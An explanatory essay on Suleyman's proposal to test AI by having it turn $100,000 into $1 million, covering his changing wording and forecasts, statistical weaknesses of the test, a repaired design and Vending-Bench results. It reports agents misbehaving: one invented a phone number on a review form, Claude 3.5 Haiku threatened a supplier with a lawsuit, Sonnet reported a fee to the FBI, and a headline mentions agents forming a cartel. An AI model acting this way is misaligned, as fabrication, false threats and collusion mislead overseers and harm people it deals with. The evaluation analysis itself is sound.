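# Artificial capable intelligence and Mustafa Suleyman's modern Turing test

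## Suleyman's proposal and how its wording has changed

Artificial capable intelligence (ACI) is Mustafa Suleyman's name for AI that can achieve complex goals in the world with very little human help. He places it before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. In 2023 he proposed testing for ACI by giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn the money into $1 million. He calls this the modern Turing test.

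Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, left its later owner Google in 2022 to start the chatbot company Inflection AI, and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI. The L.A. Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026) ranks him among the top three or four figures in the industry. He set out the test in *The Coming Wave*, a book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar and published in September 2023. Bloomberg had already reported the idea on 20 June, and Suleyman's essay on it appeared in MIT Technology Review on 14 July. He has since restated the test several times, seldom in the same words, and some of the changes would determine whether a given AI passes.

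### From talking to doing

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the original test in 1950, calling it the imitation game. In the version described in Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, a person and a machine converse in writing while a second person tries to work out which is human. If the judge can't tell, the machine passes, and Turing suggested that we could then reasonably consider it intelligent. According to Fortune, a program named Eugene Goostman was the first to pass, in 2014, and ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA have passed since. In September 2023, Suleyman said more tentatively that the models had "arguably" passed or would in the next few years.

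Either way, he thought passing the test no longer meant much. He told Bloomberg, in remarks that Fortune reprinted, that a chatbot's fluency is no evidence of what the system understands or whether it can plan over long periods, which he considers key to human intelligence. In *It's imperative* (2023), an interview with the US radio programme Marketplace, he said that what an AI can say "isn't necessarily correlated with whether it's intelligent". But Paul Topping, commenting under Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, thought the test was still meaningful so long as the judge is an expert who knows how to catch a language model out.

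In a passage from his July 2023 essay, quoted in the magazine of ACS, the Australian Computer Society, Suleyman says he doesn't want to know whether the machine is intelligent "as such", only whether it can make "a meaningful impact in the world". At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he went further and called the word "intelligence" a distraction. The earlier remarks could be read as proposing a better intelligence test, and much of the press read them that way. A Business Insider headline from June 2023 described the $1 million as a measure of "human-like intelligence". The essay is probably the better guide to what he meant, since he kept to that position afterwards.

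### What ACI means

Bloomberg's article, which Language Log quotes at length, defines ACI as "programs that can set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human intervention". In their own summary of the book, Bhaskar and Suleyman write instead that ACIs will "achieve a wide range of predetermined goals on their own". These descriptions differ significantly in whether the AI sets its goals or receives them. The test fits Bhaskar and Suleyman's wording more closely, because a person gives the AI one very general goal and the AI decides how to achieve it. The July essay describes this as hierarchical planning, in which the system breaks a goal into subgoals and keeps track of them with a lasting memory and up-to-date data about the business.

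The examples in the summary range from managing a diary and organising a retirement party to designing cancer drugs and running hospitals or invasions. Bhaskar and Suleyman complain that public debate had split between the AI already in people's phones and a speculative AGI or superintelligence. They use ACI to name what lies between the two, and in 2023 they expected it in two to five years.

Suleyman's case for the importance of the middle stage is economic. He argues in the essay that most of the world's GDP passes in some way through screens that an AI could also use, and that a vast range of business tasks requires only access to a computer. An AI connected to a company and its records could therefore sell, hire, plan and lobby, with a small team of human managers checking its work. It wouldn't need a robot body or the ability to match people at everything. He offered the test as a warning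 that AI had reached this stage. Under the proposal, an AI that makes a million dollars on the internet on its own is an ACI.

### The 2023 test, step by step

In the July essay, Suleyman tells the AI to make $1 million "on a retail web platform in a few months", starting from $100,000. In the book, the platform is Amazon. The AI has to work out everything else for itself, and Suleyman has described several times how he imagines it going. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) quotes the essay's instruction as an example of the general orders that developers now want AI agents to carry out (an agent is a model with tools and a goal that takes many steps on its own).

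The AI first reads what shoppers say online about what they like and what annoys them, and looks for a product that enough of them would buy. It then designs the product, including images and a blueprint that a factory could work from. Next it finds a manufacturer, perhaps on Alibaba, a site where factories (many of them Chinese) sell to traders, and negotiates the details and the price. In a debate with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, which The Economist filmed on 11 September 2023, Suleyman pictured the AI phoning people to negotiate and using other AIs to arrange a supply chain.

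Once it has a supplier, the AI writes a listing, puts the product up for sale on Amazon or Walmart's site, and creates and runs the marketing. The supplier drop-ships each order straight to the buyer, so the seller holds no stock, and the AI collects the revenue. The $100,000 presumably pays for the first production run and the advertising, though Suleyman doesn't break it down.

Suleyman told Marketplace that digital tools already made all of this possible in 2023, with a lot of human intervention. In his essay, he acknowledged that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was good at outlining a strategy and drafting some copy. He wanted to see one system carry out the whole process, including changing the plan when a factory quotes a bad price or a campaign fails.

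Suleyman left some steps to people. He told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a human would have to register the company and manage the bank account. Speaking to Marketplace, he mentioned a little intervention "where there are legal requirements". Registering a company is a one-time formality, but the person who manages the bank account may approve every deposit to a factory and every advertising bill, and so hold a veto over the entire business.

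### How the wording loosened

By January 2024, Suleyman's wording no longer included sums of money, so any profit would apparently be enough. *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions* (Loosley, 2024), a mailing-list copy of Business Insider's report from Davos, describes him asking whether an AI could act as an entrepreneur, a mini project manager and an inventor, and make, market and sell a product for profit. Fell (2024) quotes nearly the same words in *3 tech pioneers on the biggest AI breakthroughs*, written for the World Economic Forum.

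In December 2025 Suleyman restored the dollar amounts but no longer mentioned a product, factory or listing. He was talking to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who quotes him in *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* wondering which model would be the first to make a million dollars from a hundred thousand, and asking "can an agent deliver a 10X return on investment?" In a January 2026 post on X, Suleyman asked only that the agent "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million.

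| Version | What the AI must do | Time allowed | Help from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review essay, July 2023 | Make $1 million on a retail web platform from $100,000 | A few months | "Minimal oversight" |
| Marketplace, September 2023 | Make $1 million from $100,000, for example with a new product | A few months | A little, where the law requires it |
| Economist debate, September 2023 | Invest $100,000 in a new product, sell it and collect the revenue | Three months | Some of the "tricky steps" |
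| Davos panel, January 2024 | Invent, make and sell a product at a profit | Not stated | Not stated |
| Diamandis interview, December 2025 | Return ten times a stake of $100,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Post on X, January 2026 | "Legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million | Not stated | Not stated |

The 2023 versions specify how the agent must make the money as well as how much. An agent that made its million by trading shares or cryptocurrency would fail the July instruction, which requires a retail platform, but could pass the version in the post on X. The word "legally" in that post rules out theft and fraud, which the July instruction doesn't mention, but the post still doesn't require any of the product work.

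In his own article, Diamandis argues that an AI passed the test earlier than Suleyman expected. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X, promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and its wallet grew from $50,000 to over $1 million. It started with half the stake, had no product or manufacturer, and gained its money from the token's market price. This falls well short of the 2023 instruction, but a pass is at least arguable under the looser 2025 wording. Suleyman, however, told Diamandis in the same interview that he still expected the first pass to come in the future.

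### Revenue, profit or closing balance

No version specifies whether the $1 million is revenue, profit or the closing balance. If it is revenue, an AI could pass by selling $1 million of goods and spending $950,000 to do so, which would add only $50,000 to its initial $100,000. If it is the closing balance, which is the natural sense of "turning" one sum into another, the AI must make $900,000 in profit. If it is profit, the AI must end up with $1.1 million. At a 20% profit margin, reaching a closing balance of $1 million requires $4.5 million of sales, and making a profit of $1 million requires $5 million. The choice between profit and closing balance therefore makes little difference, but counting revenue would make the test several times easier.

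Readers have had to interpret the $1 million target for themselves. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes it as a $1 million profit. The prediction-market question *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* uses net income because it needed a criterion that could be settled. Suleyman's phrase "10X return on investment" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it means a gain of ten times the stake, but investors often use "10X" for the final value. He may not have thought the distinction important, since he told Marketplace that the goal was "not necessarily to make money" and that the dollar served as a unit of measurement. The 2023 instruction also leaves unclear whether the cost of running the AI comes out of the $100,000.

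The deadline matters more than any of this. To grow tenfold in three months, money has to more than double every month. Given a year, it has to grow by about 21 per cent a month, and given ten years, by about 26 per cent a year, which a very good investor might hope for. With no deadline, an index fund that returns 8 per cent a year would get there in thirty years, with no intelligence required. Much of the difficulty of the 2023 version therefore came from the phrase "a few months", which the later versions leave out.

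Suleyman describes the human help allowed only as "minimal" and "minor". He does not limit the number of interventions or the hours people may put in, and he does not distinguish between providing a legally required signature and stepping in when the AI has ordered the wrong thing. Two observers could therefore watch the same business make $1 million and disagree about whether the AI had done it.

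### When he expected a pass

Reports from June 2023 differ slightly on what Suleyman expected within two years. Fortune reported that he expected an AI to pass the test. The Decoder reported that he expected AI to create and sell products autonomously.

The book makes a more careful forecast than either, in a passage that a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong quotes. Suleyman thought an AI would manage the task within a year with a few minor human interventions, and probably without any human help in three to five years. Counting from the book's publication, the first forecast was for September 2024 at the latest, and the second was for between September 2026 and September 2028.

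The two-year figure matches neither, but Suleyman did use it. When Wiblin asked him about it in September 2023, he replied that he had called a pass in two years "plausible" with minor human oversight, and that the qualification was "very significant". Fortune reported the right number but omitted the human oversight. Suleyman disowned The Decoder's word "autonomously". He also told Wiblin that the book includes the same qualification, which it does, but with a date one year earlier. Either he misremembered or he had already moved to a later date.

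He wasn't consistent even within that month. In the Economist debate, he said it was "quite likely" that an ACI could do most of the task on its own within five years, but that it would not be able to do all of it. In the book, he predicted full autonomy over the same period.

At Davos in January 2024, Suleyman said the capabilities would come within five years, "certainly before the end of the decade", and would be cheap and perhaps open source. Fell's article, published two months later, gives the timeframe as "within the next decade", which looks like a looser paraphrase of the same remark. After Suleyman moved to Microsoft, The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed* reported his related view that models would act mostly autonomously within two years, but that acting reliably would take two more generations of models and up to 100 times more computing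 power.

By December 2025 the one-year and two-year forecasts had both expired, and Suleyman was not claiming that an AI had passed the test. According to a summary of his conversation with Diamandis, *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), he expected agents to pass within about two years, around 2027, and Diamandis's article gives the same year. According to the same summary, he considered the test easier than scientific work because science requires new knowledge, whereas business tasks come with plenty of logged data and people who can correct the system. In the January 2026 post he still treated ACI as a future milestone.

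A month later he told the Financial Times, as quoted in the newsletter *AI's superintelligence gamble*, that AI would fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people within 12 to 18 months. This forecast concerns office tasks, not the test, but its target date is about the same, between February and August 2027. Both dates fall within the period that the book gave in 2023 for AI to pass the test fully autonomously.

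## What a tenfold return would and would not prove

All of Suleyman's forecasts assume that an AI that makes $1 million is capable. This holds only if incapable agents rarely pass the test. Capable agents also have to pass fairly often, or ACI could exist for years before the test detected it.

### The case for the test

Most AI benchmarks consist of artificial or simplified tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a task is precise enough to serve as a benchmark, developers can also train a model on it, so the model may score well without having the ability being tested. Test questions also leak into training data.

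Suleyman's test is much harder to fake in this way. It has no answer key, and no training data includes next season's demand for garden furniture. The agent has to persuade strangers to spend their own money, and they can ask for a refund if the goods are bad. It also has to decide what to sell, whereas in most benchmarks somebody has already chosen the problem.

The closing balance reflects many skills. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) wanted the agent to handle everything from product design to marketing. He also mentioned product liability to a Financial Times columnist, in an article reposted by Today in the Markets. An agent that is good at only some of these will probably fail. If it gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. If it also notices and repairs half its mistakes, this rises to 60%.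 The final sum therefore depends on recovery from error as well as on planning and negotiation, without anyone having to score each separately.

Kenny Easwaran gave probably the best short defence of the test in a comment on Language Log. He didn't think it was a reasonable test of human-level intelligence, but he pointed out that anything that can "reliably" turn $100,000 into $1 million will soon have a lot of wealth and power. He seems right, but the test as Suleyman words it requires only one success.

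### Construct validity

Psychologists often test for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They ask whether a test has construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. In Suleyman's test, the score is a sum of money, and it is meant to measure ACI.

Construct validity has several components. The modern Turing test has very good ecological validity, or relevance to real-world settings, because the agent trades in a real market. Its content validity, or coverage of every important part of the quality being tested, is much weaker. Bhaskar and Suleyman's examples of ACI include running hospitals and designing cancer drugs, and selling a gadget on Amazon involves little of either. The Language Log post similarly noted that people in other fields might prefer to define ACI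 by success at managing a lawsuit, publishing a psychology experiment or planning a home renovation. Researchers at Google DeepMind later called the test narrow too.

The hardest requirement to meet is discriminant validity, which means that the score should track capability and not unrelated things such as luck or fame. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces this requirement to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, and expresses it with what statisticians call a latent factor model. In its simplest form:

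*x* = *λc* + *e*

Here *x* is the result, *c* is the capability, *λ* is how strongly the result depends on the capability, and *e* is everything else that affected the result. Nobody can tell from a single result how much came from *c* and how much from *e*. Results from several different tasks can separate the two, because the agent's capability carries over between tasks and its luck mostly doesn't.

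### How fast the money has to grow

The required monthly return depends on how long Suleyman's "few months" lasts. The AI commentator Nina Schick set a limit of six months for her own version of the test, which she proposed in a 2024 speech reported by Analytics India Magazine. Money must grow by about 47% a month to increase tenfold in that time.

A shop grows by buying stock, selling it and spending the proceeds on more stock. If each of these cycles earns a net return of *r*, a tenfold return takes ln 10 / ln(1 + *r*) cycles. At 30% this is 8.8, so the agent needs nine. Starting with $100,000, it would have $816,000 after the eighth cycle and $1.06 million after the ninth. Fitting nine cycles into six months gives each one about 20 days to cover ordering, manufacture, shipping, sales and payment. The agent would sell $4.2 million of goods in total, including more than $1 million in the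 last 20 days. At a net return of 10%, it would need 25 cycles of about a week each.

Drop-shipping shortens the cycles, but the agent would then spend most of its money on advertising, which usually brings in less per dollar once the keenest customers have bought. With or without drop-shipping, a pass within six months requires very high margins or a product that sells extremely fast. A well-run shop with an ordinary product would have neither, though somebody who happens to catch a fad might have both. A Language Log commenter named Seth made this point about fashion and gag gifts, where almost everything fails but a hit can make a huge amount of money, and asked how many failed products would come before and after the one success.

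### How often luck alone would pass

An agent with no business skill has a 10% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million if it gambles at fair odds until it has either $1 million or nothing. At fair odds, no bet changes its wealth on average, so its average final wealth must still be $100,000. Its probability *p* of reaching $1 million therefore satisfies *p* × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

No staking system can give a player in a fair game more than a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold return. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) attributes to the mathematician Jean Ville. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) explains that the probability that a player in a fair game ever multiplies their capital by 1/α is at most α. A single bet with a one-in-ten chance of paying ten times the stake reaches the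 limit exactly. The probability is lower in a casino, where the odds favour the house. In a market where the assets gain 5% on average over the six months, the limit rises to 10.5%.

Statisticians also use this inequality in testing by betting, a method in which they bet against a hypothesis and treat their winnings as evidence that it is false. They can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, the usual standard in many sciences, once they have multiplied their money by 20. By this method, a tenfold return rejects the hypothesis that the agent has no skill only at the 10% level. Suleyman would have to ask for $2 million to meet the usual standard.

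The 10% limit also assumes that the agent can't bet money it doesn't have. *Testing by Betting while Borrowing and Bargaining* (2024) examines what happens without this assumption. Suppose lenders let the agent fall $400,000 into debt before they stop it. With fair bets, it now reaches $1 million with a probability of 500,000/1,400,000, or about 36%, and the lenders bear most of the loss when it fails. The lender could be a casino, a broker, or a factory that gives the agent 60 days to pay.

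A developer can also run many copies. If 20 copies gamble independently, the probability that at least one passes is up to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The developer would have to stake $2 million, but at fair odds it would get that back on average. It could then publish accurate accounts for the winner without mentioning the other 19 copies.

Repeating the test makes a lucky pass much less likely. If the tries are independent, the probability that a gambling agent passes three out of three is at most 0.1%. But tries by copies of the same model may well not be independent, since the copies are likely to read the same reviews and choose similar products. If all three put their money on the same cryptocurrency, they pass or fail together and the probability is 10% again.

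Suppose one in 20 of the agents entered for the test is capable, that a capable agent passes half the time, and that the others pass 10% of the time by luck. After one pass, the probability that an agent is capable rises from 5% to 21%. After three independent passes in a row, it is 87%. These starting figures are invented, but a single pass would be weak evidence under most plausible figures.

Research on human careers has found something similar. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) find that noise and self-reinforcing success weaken the link between ability and performance, and that the very best results may be a sign of noise. Imagine 50 careful agents that always double their money in six months and 50 that gamble on a tenfold gain. About five of the gamblers pass the test, but none of the careful agents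 do, even though they are excellent sellers. Running the agents for longer and studying those still in business wouldn't necessarily help, since Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that the average skill of survivors can rise at first and then fall, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

### Why the retail condition matters

The January 2026 wording no longer mentions the retail platform, so gambling and trading would both count. An agent could pass by buying options, betting on a horse or entering one of the existing trading contests for AI models, without ever speaking to a supplier or a customer.

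Suleyman probably did not want this. He told the Financial Times columnist that his test differed from automated trading because it required "multiple sub-goals, skills and points of engagement with the world". A Language Log writer at first took the proposal for a trading test and found it puzzling, because when a trading program makes money, people usually credit its designer with the intelligence.

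An agent that beat the market year after year would show remarkable skill, but a narrower skill than the one Suleyman describes. Luck is also much harder to exclude in trading, because anyone can place a large bet in seconds. The retail condition makes the agent do the work of selling products even if it is also lucky. It doesn't remove luck altogether, since the agent can still spend the full $100,000 on a single product, such as a novelty toy.

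### Other explanations for a pass

An AI trying to make a million dollars is news, and some people will buy its product for that reason. The hundredth AI to try won't get the same attention. The owner's reputation may help too. A factory might offer a famous laboratory generous terms that it would refuse an unknown company, and a seller account with years of good reviews is worth money before the agent has done anything.

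Human help is probably the most serious problem. Suleyman would have people handle the legal formalities and "approve various points". If the agent proposes ten products and a person approves one, the person has made perhaps the most important decision in the business. A Hackaday reader expected most people to cheat by having a human carry out the AI's instructions. Help can also come earlier, through the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions. If the designer has filled it with advice on what sells, some of the profit is due to the designer.

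Even careful researchers find it hard to say what counts as human help. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They intervened five times but blamed the agent for only one of these interventions, when it lost track of login details they had given it. They attributed another to a software crash, but acknowledge that this was a judgement call. Running a business for six months would involve many more such calls, and the person making them might be the owner.

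The same trial shows how much computing can cost. The trial cost about $1,000, of which the agent used $25 to build and submit the app. Nearly all the rest went on checking, over ten days, whether Apple had approved it. The agent spent $35 an hour until, without prompting, it reorganised the work and cut this to $3. Over six months, the higher rate would come to about $153,000, more than Suleyman's entire stake, and the lower rate to about $13,000. An agent that loses money could therefore appear profitable if the developer pays for the computing and leaves it out of the accounts.

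Profit also depends on market conditions. Unskilled sellers can make money in a boom, and a new tariff or a change in the platform's rules can ruin a skilled one. Rivals can also see which listings sell well and copy them. If thousands of people run the same model, many of those agents may choose the same product and undercut each other. The first agent's profit would then be a poor guide to what later agents could earn. This weakens Suleyman's economic argument more than his claim about capability, since the first agent would still have done the work.

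### What a failure would prove

To interpret an agent's failure, we would need to know how often competent people fail. Suppose that 2% of experienced sellers could turn $100,000 into $1 million in six months. An AI as good as experienced sellers would then fail 98% of the time, so we would learn almost nothing from its failure. If 60% of them could do it, we would learn much more. Suleyman's essay gives no such figure, and neither do the articles by his critics in 2023. The growth rates above suggest the figure is low, but that is a guess.

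An agent can also fail for reasons that have little to do with business ability. Kapoor and colleagues mention CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to keep bots out), limits on how often a program may use a service, and a model's refusal to act because of its developer's policies. A bank might close the account, or a supplier might take the deposit and disappear. The risk of a dishonest supplier is a fair part of the test, since human sellers face it too.

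A lack of announced passes isn't strong evidence either. As another Language Log commenter noted, anyone who built such an agent would be stupid to release it, since it would be worth more to its owner as a secret.

### The critics of 2023

Several publications criticized the test within months of hearing about it. Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, objected that most people would fail, so by Suleyman's measure most of us aren't intelligent. But Suleyman isn't measuring intelligence, and he never said that an agent that fails is incapable. Hackaday also suggested that a spreadsheet could pass by picking mutual funds, given enough time, but this objection works only against the later versions of the test, which set no deadline.

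Hackaday also pointed out that people who have made a million dollars often sell their companies and start new ones that fail, and asked how often an AI would have to succeed before we gave it the status of a person. Legal or moral status is a separate matter, but the question about repetition is a good one, and Suleyman doesn't answer it in any of his versions of the test.

Gizmodo's *DeepMind Co-Founder Wants the 'New Turing Test' to Be Based on How...* objects that profit doesn't show whether the AI understands anything, or whether its product is any good or helps anyone. Suleyman could reply that he doesn't claim to measure understanding, and that customers who spend their own money at least expect to benefit. But sales are only rough evidence of quality. Apple approved Kapoor and colleagues' app even though its sound switch did nothing and its store screenshot had obvious formatting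 errors. The agent had also invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which the researchers discovered only from its logs. A business could likewise reach $1 million with shoddy goods and false claims, so Gizmodo's objection largely holds for any version of the test based only on the balance.

The Financial Times columnist was more sympathetic, calling the idea clever and a useful objective measure of how successful a self-directed AI can become. But the columnist worried that developers would turn the test into a goal and chase a million dollars, wasting the chance to ask AI for something like a new way to cut carbon emissions. Suleyman replied that a million dollars is easy to measure and that people can grasp it "in a split second". That is a good reason to use money in a slogan, but it doesn't address the worry. If developers train agents to maximise the probability of a tenfold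 return, they will reward recklessness, since an agent that ends with $900,000 fails as badly as one that loses everything.

Suleyman ends the column by warning that by the time an AI passes, people may be unable to do much about it. This is a problem for a test he offers as a warning, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't change until an AI passes. A series of closing balances would show agents getting closer.

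### A repaired test

A laboratory could keep Suleyman's idea and remove most of these weaknesses. It could define precisely what the test measures and what it leaves out, as Bean and colleagues recommend, and record every intervention, report costs and publish logs, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

1. The organisers publish the rules before the first run, along with what they will claim if the agent passes. The agent gets $100,000 and six months to sell physical products on a retail platform. It may not gamble, trade financial assets, borrow or buy on credit. It passes if it ends with at least $1 million in cash after paying for computing, refunds and bills. Unsold stock counts for nothing.

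2. The organisers run 20 copies and report every closing balance, including the failures. The copies start in different months and sell different kinds of product, so that they don't all depend on the same piece of luck. If each copy had a 10% chance of passing by luck, five or more of the 20 would pass only about 4% of the time.

3. Twenty experienced human sellers get the same stake, deadline and rules. Every company trades under a new name, and as far as the law allows, the organisers don't tell customers or suppliers which ones an AI is running. Only 32% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their results with a human baseline. Here the comparison is essential, because it would finally show how hard the task is.

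4. An independent auditor checks the bank, platform and computing accounts, looks for purchases by the organisers or their friends, and returns after the refund period to see how many customers sent the goods back. The auditor also reviews complaints, which goes some way towards meeting Gizmodo's objection.

5. A log records when, why and how anyone helped. The person who signs documents may refuse a decision only if it breaks the law or the platform's rules, and may not suggest a better one. The organisers publish the agents' own logs as well, so that outsiders can check who chose the product and whether the agent lied to anybody.

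Five passes out of 20 would be a sensible threshold for ruling out luck, but it would miss some capable agents. An agent that passes half the time would reach it in 99% of such experiments, but one that passes a fifth of the time would reach it in only 37%. If hardly any human sellers passed, even that weaker agent would be exceptional, and the organisers would do better to compare the agent's closing balances with the humans' than to count passes.

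The two groups would need $4 million in stakes between them. The organisers could instead start each seller with $10,000 and set a target of $100,000, which would not change the chance of a tenfold return by luck alone. The smaller target would probably be easier to reach through business, though, because many small niches could yield $90,000 of profit in six months and far fewer could yield $900,000.

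## Simulated businesses

Running twenty real businesses with $100,000 each would be slow and expensive. A simulated business needs no starting money, and researchers can repeat the simulation as often as they can pay for the computing. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI testing company Andon Labs, put AI agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. They wanted to measure long-horizon coherence, the ability to keep to a sound plan over thousands of steps. They also wanted to track how well models acquire capital, which an AI would need in many of the scenarios where it becomes dangerous.

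Other groups have since built simulated shops. *AutoVend* (2026) lists a supermarket, a cross-border shop and a set of up to four online stores that share a warehouse. The online stores are closer to Suleyman's retail platform than Vending-Bench is, but Vending-Bench is older, and Andon has scored more than 60 models on its second version.

### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It can search the web, send and read emails, and check its stock and its balance. It can't touch the machine, so it gives written instructions to a second AI, which stands in for a human worker and fills the slots, sets prices and collects the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time.

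The model sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of one). It has to save anything it will need for longer in a notepad or a database.

To buy stock, the agent finds wholesalers online and emails them. The wholesalers are real companies, but GPT-4o writes their replies, using information from the web about what each one sells. The goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them.

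A formula stands in for the customers. For each product, GPT-4o picks a reference price *r*, the base sales *B* at that price, and a price elasticity *ε*, which measures how strongly sales respond to the price *p*. The paper's description amounts roughly to:

daily sales = *B* × (1 + *ε* × (*p* − *r*) / *r*) × *m*

Here *m* covers the day of the week, the month, the weather and the choice of products. If a drink sells ten cans a day at $2 and its elasticity is −2, raising the price to $2.20 cuts sales to eight. The simulation then adds random noise and caps sales at the machine's stock. The formula has no term for advertising.

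### Lost orders

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, for up to 2,000 messages a run, and scored it on net worth, including unsold stock at wholesale price. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. The other seven models averaged between $274 and $594, and four of them lost money.

One person also played for five hours, with the same tools and no prior knowledge, and finished with $844. This person haggled and tried a wide range of products but, unlike Sonnet, didn't notice that sales rose on certain days. A single player is a very weak baseline, though the player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they tried. No model was that reliable, and Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

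Even the good results were weaker than they looked. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash. In its highest-scoring run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it already had stock in storage.

Most of the failures began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, though they were due later that day. It told the worker to fill the machine, and when the worker reported an error, the agent looked for a serious problem to explain it instead of checking again in the afternoon, as a person would have. In one run, Sonnet announced that the business had closed, and when the $2 daily fee continued, it reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened to sue a supplier who had already delivered the goods, and shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second. o3-mini began typing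 its commands as ordinary text, so nothing happened for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but recovered hundreds of messages later when it noticed the date on an email.

The data don't support the explanation that the agents stopped selling because they ran out of memory. Sonnet went on selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and across the nine models the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. Nine models are too few to settle the matter, but in a separate experiment GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history.

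### Vending-Bench 2

In November 2025 Andon released a harder version with the same $500 stake, $2 fee and average over five runs. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each run now lasts a simulated year, and some suppliers try to cheat the agent by charging outrageous prices or switching the goods. Honest suppliers bargain hard, deliveries can be late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. Unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is the bank balance on the last day, so unsold stock no longer counts.

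OpenAI's GPT-5.1 struggled because it trusted its suppliers too much. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes an example from Andon in which the model paid a supplier that turned out to have closed. The same article puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the first record holder, at just under $5,500. The next four records below are from Andon's leaderboard, and the newest is from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元.

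| Date | Model | Average closing balance | Multiple of the $500 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Just under $5,500 | 11 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 16 |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| By November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33 |

Some of these records may be due to luck. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon gives Opus 5's average a margin of error of ±$2,094. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Astra is also smaller than the ±$1,074 margin on Astra's score.

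Newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) used six runs per model. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422, while GPT-6 Sol made $14,428.

Claude Opus 4.8 was an earlier disappointment. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. One run paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model did much better when set to reason less. Andon suspects that long reasoning filled the model's memory, forcing it to condense its history more often and lose details. If so, memory matters more than the 2025 results suggested.

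The best models now stay coherent for a year. Andon finds that they keep using their tools at a steady rate to the end, whereas every model in the 2025 paper eventually stopped selling. But all these scores come from Andon, whose main business, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, is testing models for the laboratories it ranks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also lists the results, but it takes them from Andon's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

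### Ten times a small stake

Every model in the table multiplied its starting money more than tenfold. That is a larger multiple than Suleyman's target requires, though the models had a year to reach it.

The multiple is so large because the agent starts with little money. A vending machine can sell only so many drinks a day, so once the agent can afford to keep it full, extra money is of little use. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini $2,500 instead of $500, it sold only slightly more. If an agent started with Suleyman's $100,000 and made the same profit from its one machine as Gemini 4 Carbon, about $16,000, it would finish the year with $116,000, or 1.16 times its starting money.

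To make $900,000 in a year at that rate, the agent would need 57 machines, or 113 to do it in six months. It would also have to find good locations and hire people to stock the machines. In Vending-Bench, the agent starts with the business chosen, the machine installed and the storage rented. It still has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and recover from setbacks, all part of Suleyman's test, but it doesn't invent a product or persuade anybody to want it.

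The scores also exclude computing costs. A simulated year costs $810 with Astra, more than the stake, and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If the agents had to pay these bills, Astra's lead over Sol would shrink from $1,087 to $381.

### The $63,000 estimate

Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI. After subtracting the stake, this is a profit of about $171 a day, compared with about $44 a day for Gemini 4 Carbon.

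At a profit of $1 per item, a machine would have to sell 173 items a day to earn $171 after the daily fee. At $2 per item, it would have to sell 87. A good strategy therefore depends heavily on buying cheaply, and models differ a lot in how well they do this. Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted.

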